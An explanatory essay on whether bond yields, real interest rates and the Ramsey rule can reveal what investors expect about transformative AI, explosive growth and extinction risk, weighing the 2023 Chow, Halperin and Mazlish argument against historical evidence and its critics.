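# Using economics to forecast transformative AI and its risks: the unresolved questions

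## What market prices and economic data might reveal about AI

Economists often use financial prices to infer what investors expect. For instance, the gap between the yields of ordinary and inflation-linked government bonds serves as a daily estimate of expected inflation. Since 2023, some economists have similarly looked in bond yields, share prices, company investment and growth statistics for signs of whether and when AI will transform the economy or endanger humanity.

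*Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) takes the term "transformative AI" from the writer Holden Karnofsky, who meant AI that changes the course of human history at least as profoundly as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. The paper models two cases. "Aligned" AI acts in line with human values and pushes the growth of world output above 30% a year, roughly ten times the present rate. "Unaligned" AI drives humanity extinct. An existential risk is the chance of extinction or of some comparably permanent loss, and AI timelines are estimates of when AI with a stated capability or effect will arrive.

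### Why anyone would look to prices

Most AI timelines come from models of AI progress or from surveys, and these disagree by decades. Chow and colleagues collected the main forecasts available in 2023. Ajeya Cotra had compared the growth of computing power with an estimate of how much computation the human brain performs and got a median date of 2050, which she moved to 2040 two years later. In surveys, machine learning researchers expected machines to beat people at every task by around 2060. When Korinek and others asked about human-level machine intelligence, the median AI researcher gave a date before 2050 and the median economist gave one after 2070.

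The spread of forecasts is no smaller now. In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) predicted in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, a post by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, that 2027 would probably bring an AI for which a company would gladly give up all its human researchers. Their methods gave dates from February 2027 to mid-2028. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of the speed-up they now infer below 4%. By contrast, the expert panel in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gave a median date of 2050 for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the survey counts as arrived once more than half of the panel agree that it exists. These are different events, and an AI that only does research could come well before such an agreement, but that probably explains only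 part of the gap of more than twenty years.

Track records have not settled whether forecasters expect too much or too little of AI. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that most people, including AI experts, had expected too little. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared influential forecasts with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally, and found that the forecasts greatly overstate the length of real research tasks that AI can complete. Some of the best evidence is also secret. The report that most influenced the AI Futures Project came from METR, a research group whose staff spent 11 weeks at the AI company Anthropic, but Anthropic redacted the most important data, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out.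 Should they be?* (2026).

Market prices are another kind of evidence. An investor who thinks a bond is overpriced can sell it, or borrow one and sell that, and profit if the price then falls. These trades move the price, and the people making them have their own or their clients' money at stake and may never answer a survey. The efficient market hypothesis is the claim that prices already reflect the available information, because anyone who spots an error can profit by correcting it. If this is even roughly true of long-term bonds, their prices contain a forecast that nobody had to build from assumptions about AI research.

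### Yields, premia and discount factors

A bond is a loan that investors can trade. The simplest kind makes one payment on a fixed date, and its maturity, T, is the number of years until then. Its yield is the yearly return to someone who buys at today's price and holds the bond to the end. For a bond that costs P dollars now and pays $100 after T years,

yield = (100 / P)^(1/T) − 1.

A ten-year bond that pays $100 at maturity yields 3% if it sells for $74.41. If sellers drive the price down to $55.84, the yield rises to 6%. The same rise in yields lowers the price of a one-year bond by less than 3% and that of a thirty-year bond by 58%. Long bonds also span more of the years in which transformative AI might arrive, which is why most of the research concerns maturities of ten years or more.

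These yields are nominal, meaning they are not adjusted for inflation. Someone who lends $100 for a year at 5% gets back $105, but if prices rise by 3% in the meantime, goods that used to cost $100 cost $103, and the lender can buy only about 2% more than before. That 2% is the real interest rate, which is the relevant one here because people deciding whether to save care about what the money will buy.

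The real return on an ordinary bond depends on inflation, so nobody knows it in advance. In 1997 the US Treasury began selling Treasury Inflation-Protected Securities (TIPS), which remove this uncertainty because their payments rise with consumer prices. If a TIPS promises $100 and prices rise by 30% over its life, the holder receives $130. The yield on TIPS is therefore a real yield. Suppose a ten-year TIPS yields 2% and an ordinary ten-year Treasury bond yields 4.5%. The difference of 2.5 percentage points is breakeven inflation, the average inflation rate at which the two bonds would earn the same return.

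Even a TIPS yield reflects more than expected interest rates. Investors who lock in a real rate for ten years risk a loss if rates rise and they have to sell early, so they usually want compensation. If they expect one-year real rates to average 1.5% over the decade and the ten-year TIPS yields 2%, the remaining half a percentage point, or 50 basis points, is a term premium. TIPS are also harder to trade than ordinary Treasury bonds, which adds a liquidity premium. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r*?*, think these premia greatly complicate the reading of real yields. They remove the premia using four statistical models, because no single model is reliable enough. Chow and colleagues prefer the raw yields and judge the distortion to be "plausibly not too large".

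The term premium is a kind of risk premium, the extra expected return that investors require for holding a risky asset. Suppose next year is equally likely to bring a boom or a slump. A safe bond pays $100 either way, while a share pays $120 in a boom and $80 in a slump, which averages $100. If the bond sells for $96 and the share for $94.80, their expected returns are 4.2% and 5.5%. The share's risk premium is the difference, 1.3 percentage points.

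Investors pay less for the share, even though its average payment is the same, because it pays least when money is scarce. Finance theory expresses this with the stochastic discount factor, which is what one unit of consumption at a future date, in a given state of the world, is worth today. In the example, suppose a dollar has a discount factor of 0.90 in the boom, when people are comfortable, and 1.02 in the slump, when they badly need it. Multiplying each payment by the discount factor for its state and averaging over the two states gives the prices above, $96 for the bond and $94.80 for the share. A safe bond's payment never varies, so its price depends only on the average discount factor. Andrews and Farboodi (2025) study bonds for this reason in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* A share price can move because investors expect different profits, whereas the price of a truly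 safe bond moves only when they value future money differently.

### The argument of 2023

The best-known use of these ideas is an essay that Chow, Halperin and Mazlish published in January 2023 on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site where many people worry about AI. People who expect to be enormously rich in thirty years have little reason to save for that time, and people who expect humanity to be extinct by then have none. Both would save less and borrow more, and real interest rates would rise until enough people were willing to lend again. (For growth, economists write this as the Ramsey rule.) But rates were low: the thirty-year real yield in the United States ended 2022 at 1.6%, and Britain had sold a fifty-year inflation-linked bond at −2.4% in autumn 2021. Chow and colleagues concluded that either investors were right and transformative AI was unlikely in the next 30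 to 50 years, or investors were radically underestimating how soon it would come. In the second case, real rates were too low, and anyone who knew better could borrow cheaply or bet on a rise. They leaned towards the view that investors were right, partly because they roughly estimated that an error of that size would leave $1 trillion to be made in the US Treasury market alone.

They called this an outside view because it requires no knowledge of how AI systems work, and they recommended it as one model among several. It is particularly attractive for a subject without precedents, where forecasters cannot look up how often similar events have happened.

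Real interest rates were chosen over share prices because the prospect of either extinction or rapid growth raises real rates, but the two can move share prices in opposite directions. Extinction would make shares worthless. Rapid growth may raise profits, but it also raises the interest rate at which investors discount them, so share prices could still fall. The firm that builds transformative AI also may not be listed on a stock exchange, or may not get to keep its profits.

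On 19 November 2026, their first day of trading, Anthropic's shares rose nearly 17% above the offer price, within weeks of well-publicised warnings that AI might soon kill large numbers of people. The Business Times' *The end might be nigh. Here, have some Anthropic shares* (2026) called this both perverse and sensible, on the grounds that buyers keep their gains if the warnings are wrong and nothing matters any more if they are right. That reasoning applies to choosing between shares and other investments, none of which pays anything after extinction, but not to choosing between investing and spending the money now. Fear of extinction would raise interest rates by affecting the second choice.

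### From AI capability to bond prices

The inference from bonds runs backwards along a chain of causes:

AI capability → consumption or survival → the value of future money → bond prices

A new AI capability could affect bond prices by changing how much people will be able to consume or their chance of being alive, which changes what a future dollar is worth to them today and so what they will pay for a bond. A researcher who sees only the bond price has to assume that every step works as supposed, and each is open to doubt. The two conclusions of 2023 cover every possibility only if all the steps hold. If one fails, yields could stay low even though investors fully expect transformative AI.

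Economists and people inside the AI industry have disagreed for years about whether more capable AI will bring economic growth. Asterisk's *Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) describes how they remain far apart even when they have incentives to find common ground. An investor could therefore expect extremely capable AI by 2030 but only ordinary growth. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) also objected that "economic growth" is not really one thing. The argument that growth from AI will raise interest rates depends on growth making an extra dollar matter less to people, and if AI keeps inventing new things worth buying, the extra dollar may matter as much as ever. The argument that extinction risk will raise rates has a similar gap, since more capable AI increases that risk only if its makers fail to control it, and how likely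 that is remains in dispute.

Uncertainty and premia might offset the effect of expected AI growth on interest rates. A household that might become rich through AI, but might instead lose its income, has a reason to save more as a precaution, which lowers interest rates. *Equity Duration and Interest Rates* (Gormsen and Lazarus, 2025) splits any change in long-run real rates into changes in expected growth, uncertainty and pure discounting. The observed yield combines all three, plus a term premium, so a flat yield could mean that nothing has changed or that large changes have cancelled out.

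It is unclear whose beliefs interest rates reflect. The simplest models treat the whole economy as one household that shares in all the gains. But actual bond buyers may own few shares and live on wages that AI could reduce, so they might want more safe savings just as total output starts to grow rapidly. Caleb Maresca of New York University has modelled such an economy. According to the abstract, which appeared in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth in the model rises from 2% to 11% a year while the safe interest rate falls to near zero.

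The chain of reasoning from AI to bond yields assumes that the US government will pay in full. If investors are not certain of that, AI could also change yields by changing how likely they think a default is. Faster growth would improve the expected state of the public finances, which would make Treasury bonds safer and lower their yields, whereas consumption smoothing predicts that faster growth would raise them.

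Traders may not be thinking about transformative AI at all. A fund manager can buy a thirty-year bond after studying the inflation outlook without ever considering human extinction. Still, there is evidence that investors are paying attention to AI. *Does AI Raise or Lower Neutral Rates*, from the large bond manager PIMCO, suggests that AI may lower interest rates in the medium term even if it raises growth later. Central bankers are debating the effects of AI too. Christensen and Rudebusch report that Michael Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve, expects AI to raise the long-run real rate, while its chair, Kevin Warsh, expects AI to hold down inflation, which would leave room for lower rates. Andrews and Farboodi found that long-term yields fell around the release dates of major AI models. But an investor can follow AI closely and expect its economic effects to be similar to the internet's,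 without expecting 30% growth or human extinction.

In the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), an interview from 31 March, Halperin, who wrote the 2023 argument with two co-authors, discussed how much the method can detect. The thirty-year real yield that morning was 2.75%, the highest in at least 20 years, and it has since attracted rival explanations. Halperin considered it far below what it would be if investors shared the beliefs common in San Francisco. He argued that growth above 10% a year would push rates up a lot, but that growth of 5%, though astounding compared with the present 2% or 3%, would be hard to detect in interest rates.

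## How expected growth moves real interest rates

Halperin's reasoning uses the Ramsey rule, which ties the real interest rate to how fast people expect their consumption to grow. Frank Ramsey published the theory of saving it comes from in 1928.

### Deriving the Ramsey rule

Suppose a woman consumes $50,000 worth of goods this year and expects to consume 2% more next year. She can lend a dollar for a year at the real interest rate r, giving up a dollar's worth of goods now for (1 + r) dollars' worth next year.

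Next year's goods are worth less to her for two reasons. She is impatient, so the same enjoyment a year later is worth only 1/(1 + ρ) as much. She will also be richer, and an extra dollar benefits a richer person less. Economists usually assume that the value of an extra dollar is proportional to 1/c^γ, where c is consumption. If γ = 1, an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone who consumes twice as much, and if γ = 2, a quarter as much. (Many papers instead report 1/γ, called the "elasticity of intertemporal substitution".) So if her consumption grows by g, the value of an extra dollar shrinks to 1/(1 + g)^γ of what it was.

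Lending one more dollar leaves her neither better nor worse off when

1 = (1 + r) / [(1 + ρ)(1 + g)^γ].

Solving for r and ignoring the products of small numbers gives the Ramsey rule:

r = ρ + γg.

The market interest rate has to settle where the typical person wants neither to lend nor to borrow, because every loan needs both a lender and a borrower. At a higher rate she would want to lend, and at a lower one she would want to borrow.

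If ρ = 1% and expected growth rises from 2% to 5%, the real interest rate rises from 3% to 6% when γ = 1 and from 5% to 11% when γ = 2. Chow and colleagues use γ = 1 and ρ = 1% as their benchmark, which gives an interest rate of 31% for growth of 30%.

Nobody knows γ precisely. According to Chow and colleagues, economists usually set 1/γ between 0.2 and 2, which puts γ between 0.5 and 5. A rise in expected growth from 2% to 5% could therefore add anywhere from 1.5 to 15 percentage points to the interest rate. One estimate based on mortgage borrowing implies an even higher γ of 10. The direction of the effect depends much less on the details of the model. Chow and colleagues find that a pure increase in growth still raises the rate in models with overlapping generations and in models where people cannot insure their wages. Separately from growth, precautionary saving lowers the rate, and a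 risk of extinction raises it in the same way as greater impatience would.

### Why the date of arrival matters

The buyer of a T-year bond compares a dollar today with a dollar in T years, so what matters to her is how much richer she will be by then. Her yield is

yield = ρ + γ × (average yearly growth over the T years).

A bond that matures before growth speeds up is unaffected. The table shows the real yields that would follow if investors were certain that growth would jump from 2% to 30% on a known date, with ρ = 1% and γ = 1.

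| Growth jumps after | 10-year yield | 20-year yield | 30-year yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 17% | 24% | 26% |
| 15 years | 3% | 10% | 17% |
| 25 years | 3% | 3% | 8% |

An investor cannot tell from a single yield when growth will jump. A thirty-year yield of 17% would also be consistent with steady growth of 16% from now on. The investor would have to compare maturities. If the ten-year yield were 3% and the twenty-year yield 10%, growth would have to accelerate in the second decade. Events after the longest bond matures do not affect any yield, so US bonds, which mature within thirty years, provide no information about a transformation forty years away.

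### Evidence since 1985

In their November 2023 draft, which they have since revised, Chow and colleagues test the rule in three ways. The simplest compares yields on inflation-linked government bonds with the economic growth that followed. They took the yield on the last trading day of each year, starting in 1985 for Britain, 1991 for Canada, 1995 for Australia and 1999 for the United States, and plotted it against growth over the life of the bond. Higher yields tended to come before faster growth, at ten, fifteen and twenty years. At the end of 2022, the ten-year real yield was 1.6% in the United States and −0.2% in Britain. Their fitted line would predict average growth of 2.6% and 0.7% over the next decade, though they warn against taking these predictions seriously.

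These plots contain far fewer independent observations than points. Only the United States and Britain have data for the twenty-year comparison, and the British series starts in 1986, so by 2022 it covered fewer than two separate twenty-year periods. Most points cover nearly the same years as their neighbours. Chow and colleagues also note that populations aged and retirements lengthened over this time, which could have changed interest rates regardless of what investors thought about growth.

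Their second test, which is better, uses ten-year forecasts of growth and inflation for 89 countries, collected over about thirty years by Consensus Economics, a company that polls professional forecasters. For the countries with inflation-linked bonds, Chow and colleagues compared the bonds' yields with expected growth. For the wider group, they calculated a real rate by subtracting forecast inflation from the yield on ordinary ten-year bonds. In both cases they also subtracted an estimate of default risk, based on the price of insurance against a government's failure to pay.

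Where forecasters expected one percentage point more growth, real yields on inflation-linked bonds were about 0.6 points higher. In the wider group of countries, the difference was only about 0.2 points. Chow and colleagues attribute some of this gap to noise in measuring inflation expectations and default risk, especially in emerging markets. That may be right, but random noise in an interest rate normally makes an estimate less precise without shrinking it. For noise to explain the smaller estimate, the errors would have to be related to growth. Otherwise, the link between growth and rates would have to be weaker in those countries.

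They put more trust in a comparison of changes, because it isn't affected if they always misjudge a country's default risk by the same amount. When forecasters raised their ten-year growth forecast by one percentage point, real yields rose by 0.2 to 1 percentage points, depending on the measure and on whether the change was from one survey to the next or over two or five years. The twelve estimates averaged 0.53. All were positive, and all but one were statistically significant at the 5% level.

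If the rule holds exactly, this coefficient is γ. A value of 0.53 is at the bottom of the usual range, and implies that a rise in expected growth from 2% to 5% would raise the interest rate by 1.6 percentage points instead of 3. That value may be too low for AI. Foreigners can lend to a single country whose prospects improve, which limits the rise in its interest rate, but there would be no outside lenders if AI led the whole world to expect faster growth.

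Changes in expected growth accounted for only 1% to 10% of the variation in yield changes, and Chow and colleagues accept that much else moves real rates. This is a weaker objection than it looks. Expected ten-year growth hardly ever changes by much, so it could not have explained a great deal even if the rule were exactly right. They also removed every case in which expected growth had moved by more than half a point between consecutive surveys, to guard against outliers. (Putting these back left the signs the same and most of the results significant.)

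Causation is harder to establish, because a financial crisis, for example, might lower both growth forecasts and real yields without one affecting the other. The third test would have addressed this by using announcements of new patents, which could raise expected growth for reasons that have little to do with saving or central banks. The draft's introduction describes the results as confirming a clear link, but the section reserved for them contains only the words "In progress". The abstract of the December 2024 version, reprinted in Climateer Investing's *Transformative AI, existential risk, and real interest rates* (2025), also states that higher growth expectations cause higher rates, and cites cross-country data as the evidence. That claim is too strong on the basis of the surveys alone, which support the positive association the theory predicts but do not rule out a common cause.

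### Why longer histories show a weaker link

Economists who looked at longer periods had mostly come to a different conclusion. In *The Equilibrium Real Funds Rate*, Hamilton, Harris and colleagues (2015) assembled interest rates for 17 countries, going back as far as 1800, and more detailed data for the decades since the Second World War. They averaged growth and real rates over long periods to smooth out booms and recessions. Some samples showed a positive relationship, but it was modest and depended on which years and countries they included. They became sceptical of any analysis that treats growth as central to determining real rates.

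The measured relationship between growth and real interest rates can be fragile. Econbrowser's *What is the new normal for the real interest rate?* (2015) compared average growth with the average real rate over seven US business cycles between 1969 and 2007 and found a negative correlation. Leaving out the short expansion that ended in 1981 made it modestly positive.

Chow and colleagues have two replies, one of which concerns maturity. Hamilton and colleagues used short-term rates, which central banks control. When a central bank raises the real rate above the level the economy would otherwise settle at, borrowing and spending fall and growth slows, so high rates coincide with low growth. Over a decade or more, prices and wages have time to adjust, and the effect of growth on rates should dominate. The 1981 episode fits this account well, since the Federal Reserve was then using very high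 interest rates to bring inflation down.

The other reply is that historical studies usually have to guess what inflation people expected, which they do by extrapolating from past inflation. In September 2023, US inflation over the previous year was 3.7%, so a simple extrapolation would have predicted 3.7% for the year ahead, while professional forecasters expected 2.7%. An error of one percentage point in expected inflation produces an equally large error in the real rate, about the size of the effects these studies are trying to measure.

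But neither reply fully answers *Why so low for so long?* by Borio, Disyatat and colleagues (2019). Their data cover 19 countries from 1870 to 2016, excluding the world wars, and their main results use ten-year government bonds. They extrapolated inflation from the past, but repeated the analysis with other methods, including one that assumes people forecast inflation rationally. They tested whether growth, demographics and other influences on saving and investment had the effect on real rates that theory predicts, and whether that effect stayed reasonably stable across periods. They found little evidence that it did. Real rates shifted instead when the monetary system changed, for example between the gold standard and the post-war Bretton Woods system of fixed exchange rates. They also cite Lunsford and West's earlier study of the United States from 1890 to 2015, which found only weak links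 between real rates and the growth of output, consumption or productivity.

The two sides differ mainly in the years they study. Borio and colleagues say that some of the expected relationships appear in the last thirty years, nearly the same period that Chow and colleagues studied. They suspect this is a coincidence. If growth and interest rates both happened to drift downwards, they would look connected in that period and in few others. Chow and colleagues would answer that recent data are better, since only recent data include inflation-linked bonds and surveys of expected growth. Anyone studying the 1880s has to use some substitute for what people expected, and a poor substitute makes a real effect look smaller than it is.

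Growth forecasts and real yields moved together from one survey to the next, which two series that merely share a slow downward trend would not usually do. This is evidence against coincidence, so a positive link in recent decades seems likely. It is less clear that the link is a permanent feature of economies, and a change as large as transformative AI might well bring a new monetary system.

### When growth does not make an extra dollar less valuable

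Chow and colleagues discuss several cases in which richer people might value an extra dollar as much as before.

People may care about how much they consume compared with others, which economists call an external habit. In the extreme case, a person's satisfaction depends only on the gap between her own consumption and the average. If AI then raises everyone's consumption by the same amount, the gap is unchanged, an extra dollar is worth as much as before, and interest rates don't change. But this is a very special case. If people instead care about how much they consume above 90% of the average, doubling everyone's consumption doubles this margin too, and the interest rate rises as much as under the ordinary rule.

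Households may also be short-sighted. If nobody sees the acceleration coming, rates cannot reflect it. Chow and colleagues argue that long-term rates will still rise if traders see it coming and households don't, because traders who expect high interest rates in 2040 will not accept a low yield on a bond that matures in 2050. This argument requires short-term rates to rise once the boom arrives. Households that never look ahead might not push them up by saving less, so the rise might depend on companies competing for funds to invest.

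New goods are the most serious of these problems. In 1900 no amount of money could buy antibiotics or a flight across the Atlantic, and inventions like these give rich people new reasons to want another dollar. Chow and colleagues cite work by the economist Philip Trammell showing that a steady supply of new goods can keep extra consumption valuable for ever, even as consumption grows without limit. The rule is easy to adapt. If new goods raise the value of an extra dollar by a% a year at any given level of consumption, then

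r = ρ + γg − a.

If γ = 1 and both growth and a were 30%, new goods would cancel the whole effect on interest rates. The prospect of extinction would still raise rates, because nobody would be alive to consume the new goods.

In a related objection on Marginal Revolution, Nicholas Decker points out that growth can mean more goods or better goods. Televisions, for example, have become both cheaper and much better. He argues that if everything kept its price but greatly improved in quality, a future dollar would buy more enjoyment than a dollar today. People would then want to save more, and falling interest rates could be a sign of AI's arrival.

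Whether this follows depends on γ. Suppose the quality of everything doubles while prices and quantities stay the same, and that twice the quality is as good as twice the quantity. Each dollar then buys twice as much, but people also have twice as much, so each unit is worth less to them. If γ is 1, each unit is worth half as much and the two effects cancel. A future dollar becomes more valuable only if γ is below 1. Most macroeconomists assume it is 1 or higher, in which case Decker's mechanism leaves rates unchanged or raises them. The survey estimate of 0.53 would support Decker's argument if it does measure γ. Goods that meet entirely new needs, as in Trammell's work, can keep rates low whatever γ is.

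Cowen predicted in a March 2024 column that AI would raise real interest rates "for a considerable period of time". He presented this as a departure from the usual view that rates fall as countries get richer, because lending becomes safer and there is more wealth to save. In the Ramsey rule, the interest rate depends on how fast consumption is growing, not on its level. If AI made people a hundred times richer but their consumption then stopped growing, the rate would be just ρ.

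### From ordinary growth to 30%

The survey evidence comes from economies that mostly grow by 1% to 4% a year, and from changes in expected growth of half a percentage point or less. Growth of 30% is far outside that range. At that rate, people would consume nearly 14 times as much after ten years and about 2,600 times as much after thirty. The assumption that an extra dollar loses value at a constant rate, governed by γ, might be adequate for someone whose income doubles over a working life but quite wrong for increases this large.

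The 2023 argument depends only on the rough size of the effect, so it would survive a large error in the estimate. If expected growth rose from 2% to 30%, an increase of 28 percentage points, the average estimate of 0.53 implies that the interest rate would rise by about 15 points. Even the lowest estimate, 0.19, implies a rise of more than 5 points. Increases of that size would be hard to miss. The effect would disappear only if the link between growth and interest rates broke down almost completely, and new goods are the most plausible reason it might.

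Delaying the jump in growth weakens the signal much more. If the jump is 25 years away, only five years of fast growth fall within the life of a thirty-year bond, and the rise in its yield shrinks to 2.5 percentage points on the average estimate and 0.9 on the lowest. When Hamilton and colleagues forecast the US real rate statistically, their confidence intervals were one to two points wide. Low real yields are therefore good evidence that investors don't expect explosive growth within about fifteen years, provided the rest of the argument holds, but fairly poor evidence about whether they expect it in 25 years.

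The closest historical precedent is the industrial revolution, when growth also rose roughly tenfold. Paul Schmelzing's reconstruction of interest rates over several centuries shows a steady decline in real rates, with no sign of a lasting jump. However, if growth per person went from about 0.1% a year to 1%, the rule with γ = 1 predicts a rise of less than one percentage point, spread over generations. Chow and colleagues think Schmelzing's decline partly reflects governments becoming less likely to default, and they note that his rates rise sharply during the Napoleonic wars, when lenders had good reason to doubt they would be repaid. A change in default risk could easily have hidden a rise of less than one point, but not one of 15 points.

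An AI boom might also bring a different kind of growth from the one the regressions cover. The Ramsey rule links real interest rates to consumption growth, whereas Chow and colleagues define aligned transformative AI by output growth. In the early years of a boom, much of the extra output could go into data centres, power stations and robots, with consumption catching up later. Yields on shorter bonds would then rise by less than the output figures imply.

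The gains could also bypass most households. The Bank for International Settlements' *Annual Economic Report 2026* simulates economies in which workers and owners of capital form separate households. The natural rate of interest, meaning the real short-term rate once temporary disturbances have passed, rises both when AI gives productivity a limited boost and when growth becomes explosive. In a further scenario, automation takes so much income from workers that there are too few customers for what the machines could produce. Companies stop automating, and growth falls below its old trend. The natural rate rises at first, then falls below its starting level. An investor who foresaw this scenario could expect very capable AI and still accept a low yield on a thirty-year bond.

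## How a risk of extinction enters bond prices

A risk of extinction affects bond prices more simply than growth does. If nobody is alive when a bond matures, the payment is worthless, however large.

### Adding a hazard rate to the rule

The hazard rate, λ, is the chance that humanity dies out in a given year, provided it has survived until then. A woman who lends a dollar for a year will be there to spend the repayment with probability 1 − λ. Lending one more dollar therefore leaves her neither better nor worse off when

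1 = (1 − λ)(1 + r) / [(1 + ρ)(1 + g)^γ].

Ignoring the products of small numbers as before,

r = ρ + λ + γg.

If ρ = 1%, g = 2% and γ = 1, the real interest rate is 3% with no risk of extinction and 4% if λ = 1%. A hazard rate of 1% a year amounts to a 26% chance of extinction over thirty years.

Each percentage point of yearly extinction risk adds one point to the interest rate whatever the value of γ, so the wide disagreement about γ doesn't matter here. Chow and colleagues find that the risk raises the rate in every class of model they consider, even those in which growth has no effect on it. In theory, then, the link between extinction risk and interest rates is more robust than the link between growth and interest rates, but it is less certain that people behave as the theory requires.

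The argument applies only to extinction. People who survive a war or depression can still collect on a safe bond, and they may need the money badly, so the risk of such a disaster can lower interest rates.

### Why doom and bliss look alike

Andrews and Farboodi point out that limitless abundance would affect bond prices in the same way as extinction. If everyone could already consume whatever they wanted, an extra dollar would be of no use to them. The stochastic discount factor is zero in both futures. Finance theory normally rules out a discount factor of zero, because an asset that paid only in such a future would cost nothing today, and investors would all want a free chance of being paid. That argument doesn't apply here, because investors would have no reason to want a payment that arrives when everyone is dead or has no use for money.

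Explosive growth brings people close to bliss fairly quickly. If consumption grows 30% a year, people consume 190 times as much after twenty years, and with γ = 1 an extra dollar is worth 1/190 of what it was. We therefore can't tell from a high bond yield alone whether investors expect explosive growth or fear extinction.

It is possible to work out how much either prospect can raise a yield. Suppose a bond pays one dollar in T years and sells for P₀ when investors see no chance of doom or bliss. They then come to believe that one or the other will arrive before the bond matures with probability p, and that otherwise everything will go on as they had expected. The dollar is worth nothing in the first case and P₀ in the second, so the price falls to

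P = (1 − p)P₀.

If interest compounds continuously, which simplifies the algebra, the yield is −ln(P)/T. The fall in price therefore raises the yield by

−ln(1 − p)/T.

For p = 50%, −ln(1 − p) is 0.693, so a ten-year yield rises by 6.9 percentage points and a thirty-year yield by 2.3. (Yearly compounding gives slightly larger figures.) Both bonds lose half their value, but the holder of the longer bond receives the compensation over three times as many years. The table gives the rise, in percentage points, for other probabilities.

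| Chance of doom or bliss before maturity | 10-year yield | 20-year yield | 30-year yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 25% | 2.9 | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| 50% | 6.9 | 3.5 | 2.3 |
| 90% | 23.0 | 11.5 | 7.7 |

These figures are ceilings, other things equal, and are far below the yields that follow if investors are certain of explosive growth. With ρ = 1% and γ = 1, a jump in growth from 2% to 30% after fifteen years raises the thirty-year yield by 14 points if investors are certain it is coming, but by only 2.2 points if they think it has a 50% chance. A bond's price is an average over possible futures, so a 50% chance of ordinary growth keeps the price at half its old level or more, however little the bond is worth if growth jumps.

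This weakens the 2023 argument considerably. In a 2022 survey that Chow and colleagues cite, the median machine learning researcher gave a 10% chance that human-level AI would lead to extinction or something similarly bad. Even if investors agreed, and expected all of that risk to fall within thirty years, the thirty-year yield would rise by less than 0.4 percentage points. Statistical estimates of the normal real rate are uncertain by more than that. Inferring investors' beliefs from the yield also requires knowing what the yield would have been without AI. The thirty-year real yield of 2.75% in March 2026 is consistent with a 50% chance of doom or bliss if it would otherwise have been about 0.4%, and with no chance if it would have been 2.75% anyway. Low yields are good evidence that investors do not consider either outcome almost certain within a few decades, but poor evidence that they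 put the chance below 10% or 20%.

A risk of extinction raises the yield by exactly the ceiling, because it makes no difference to the holder of a thirty-year bond whether humanity dies out in the first year or the twenty-ninth. A possible jump in growth raises the yield by less, because abundance takes time to build up. Suppose there is a 50% chance that growth will jump from 2% to 30%, again with γ = 1. If the jump would come twenty years before a thirty-year bond matures, the yield rises by 2.3 percentage points, which is almost the ceiling. If it would come five years before, the yield rises by 1.4 points. If it would come only two years before, the yield rises by just 0.7 points, because people would be richer at maturity but still far from having all they want.

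In principle, this difference could help show whether investors fear extinction or expect faster growth. An even chance of extinction five years from now would raise the ten-year yield by 6.9 percentage points, while an even chance of growth jumping to 30% then would raise it by 4.3. But the thirty-year yield would rise by 2.3 points in both cases, and a somewhat lower chance of extinction would raise the ten-year yield by as much as the jump in growth.

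### Comparing two assets that pay on the same date

Andrews and Farboodi check whether changes in p explain a movement in bond prices by comparing the prices of TIPS and ordinary Treasury bonds. Suppose a TIPS that makes a single payment in twenty years costs $60 and an ordinary Treasury bond that pays on the same day costs $40. If investors decide there is a 50% chance of doom or bliss by then, the prices fall to $30 and $20, but the ordinary bond still costs two-thirds as much as the TIPS. Each price equals (1 − p) multiplied by what the payment is worth on average in all the other futures, so (1 − p) cancels when one price is divided by the other.

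If the ratio moves, something other than p must have changed, such as how much inflation investors expect. For these two bonds, the ratio moves exactly when breakeven inflation does, so anyone can use published yields to check whether it moved. Andrews and Farboodi found that the ratio moved around the release of AI models, so changing odds of doom or bliss cannot fully explain the changes in yields on those dates.

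The test only works in one direction, so a moving ratio doesn't prove that p stayed the same, nor does a constant ratio prove that p changed. The test is also less reliable for abundance than for extinction, because if a boom is only a few years old when the bonds mature, the discount factor is low but not zero, and any unusual inflation during the boom would affect the ratio.

### Do people who expect to die save less?

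The Cold War offers the closest thing to a large-scale test. Slemrod (1988), *Fear of Nuclear War and Intercountry Differences in the Rate of Saving*, compared private saving rates in twenty rich countries between 1981 and 1984. Gallup had asked people in each country to rate the chance of a world war in the next ten years on a scale from 0 to 10. In 1986, 49% of Americans but only 15% of Japanese put the chance at 50% or more. After allowing for income growth, the age of the population, public pensions and how many older men worked, the study found that the private saving rate was 4.1 percentage points lower where the share of people who thought war this likely was ten points higher. The journal version, Slemrod (1990), covers nineteen countries and gives the same figure.

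The effect is suspiciously large. If only the additional 10% of people changed their behaviour, each would have to cut saving by about 41% of their income. The estimate seems more likely to reflect other differences between countries than greater worry among everyone else there. It rests on twenty observations, and Slemrod gave more weight to larger countries. When he weighted all countries equally, the effect fell to 2.2 points and was no longer statistically significant.

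Slemrod had found the same pattern over time within the United States. His 1986 paper, *Saving and the Fear of Nuclear War*, added measures of the nuclear threat to a standard saving equation and found that greater fear went with lower saving after the Second World War. However, Russett and Lackey, whose work Slemrod cites, found no consistent relationship over time in several advanced countries. The end of the Cold War doesn't fit the pattern well either. The share of Americans who thought the chance of a world war was at least 50% fell from 52% in 1983 to 29% in 1989. Slemrod's cross-country estimate implies that this drop should have raised the private saving rate by more than nine percentage points, but American saving drifted down over those years.

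Comparing individuals avoids some of these problems. Russett and Slemrod (1992), in *Diminished Expectations of Nuclear War and Increased Personal Savings*, used telephone surveys of Americans from April and October 1990. People who were more afraid of nuclear war were less likely to be saving, and they planned to save less in the future relative to what they already saved. This held after controlling for many demographic, economic and psychological characteristics. (Chow and colleagues' 2023 draft mistakenly reports the opposite.) Differences in gloominess or patience that the survey didn't capture could still explain the result.

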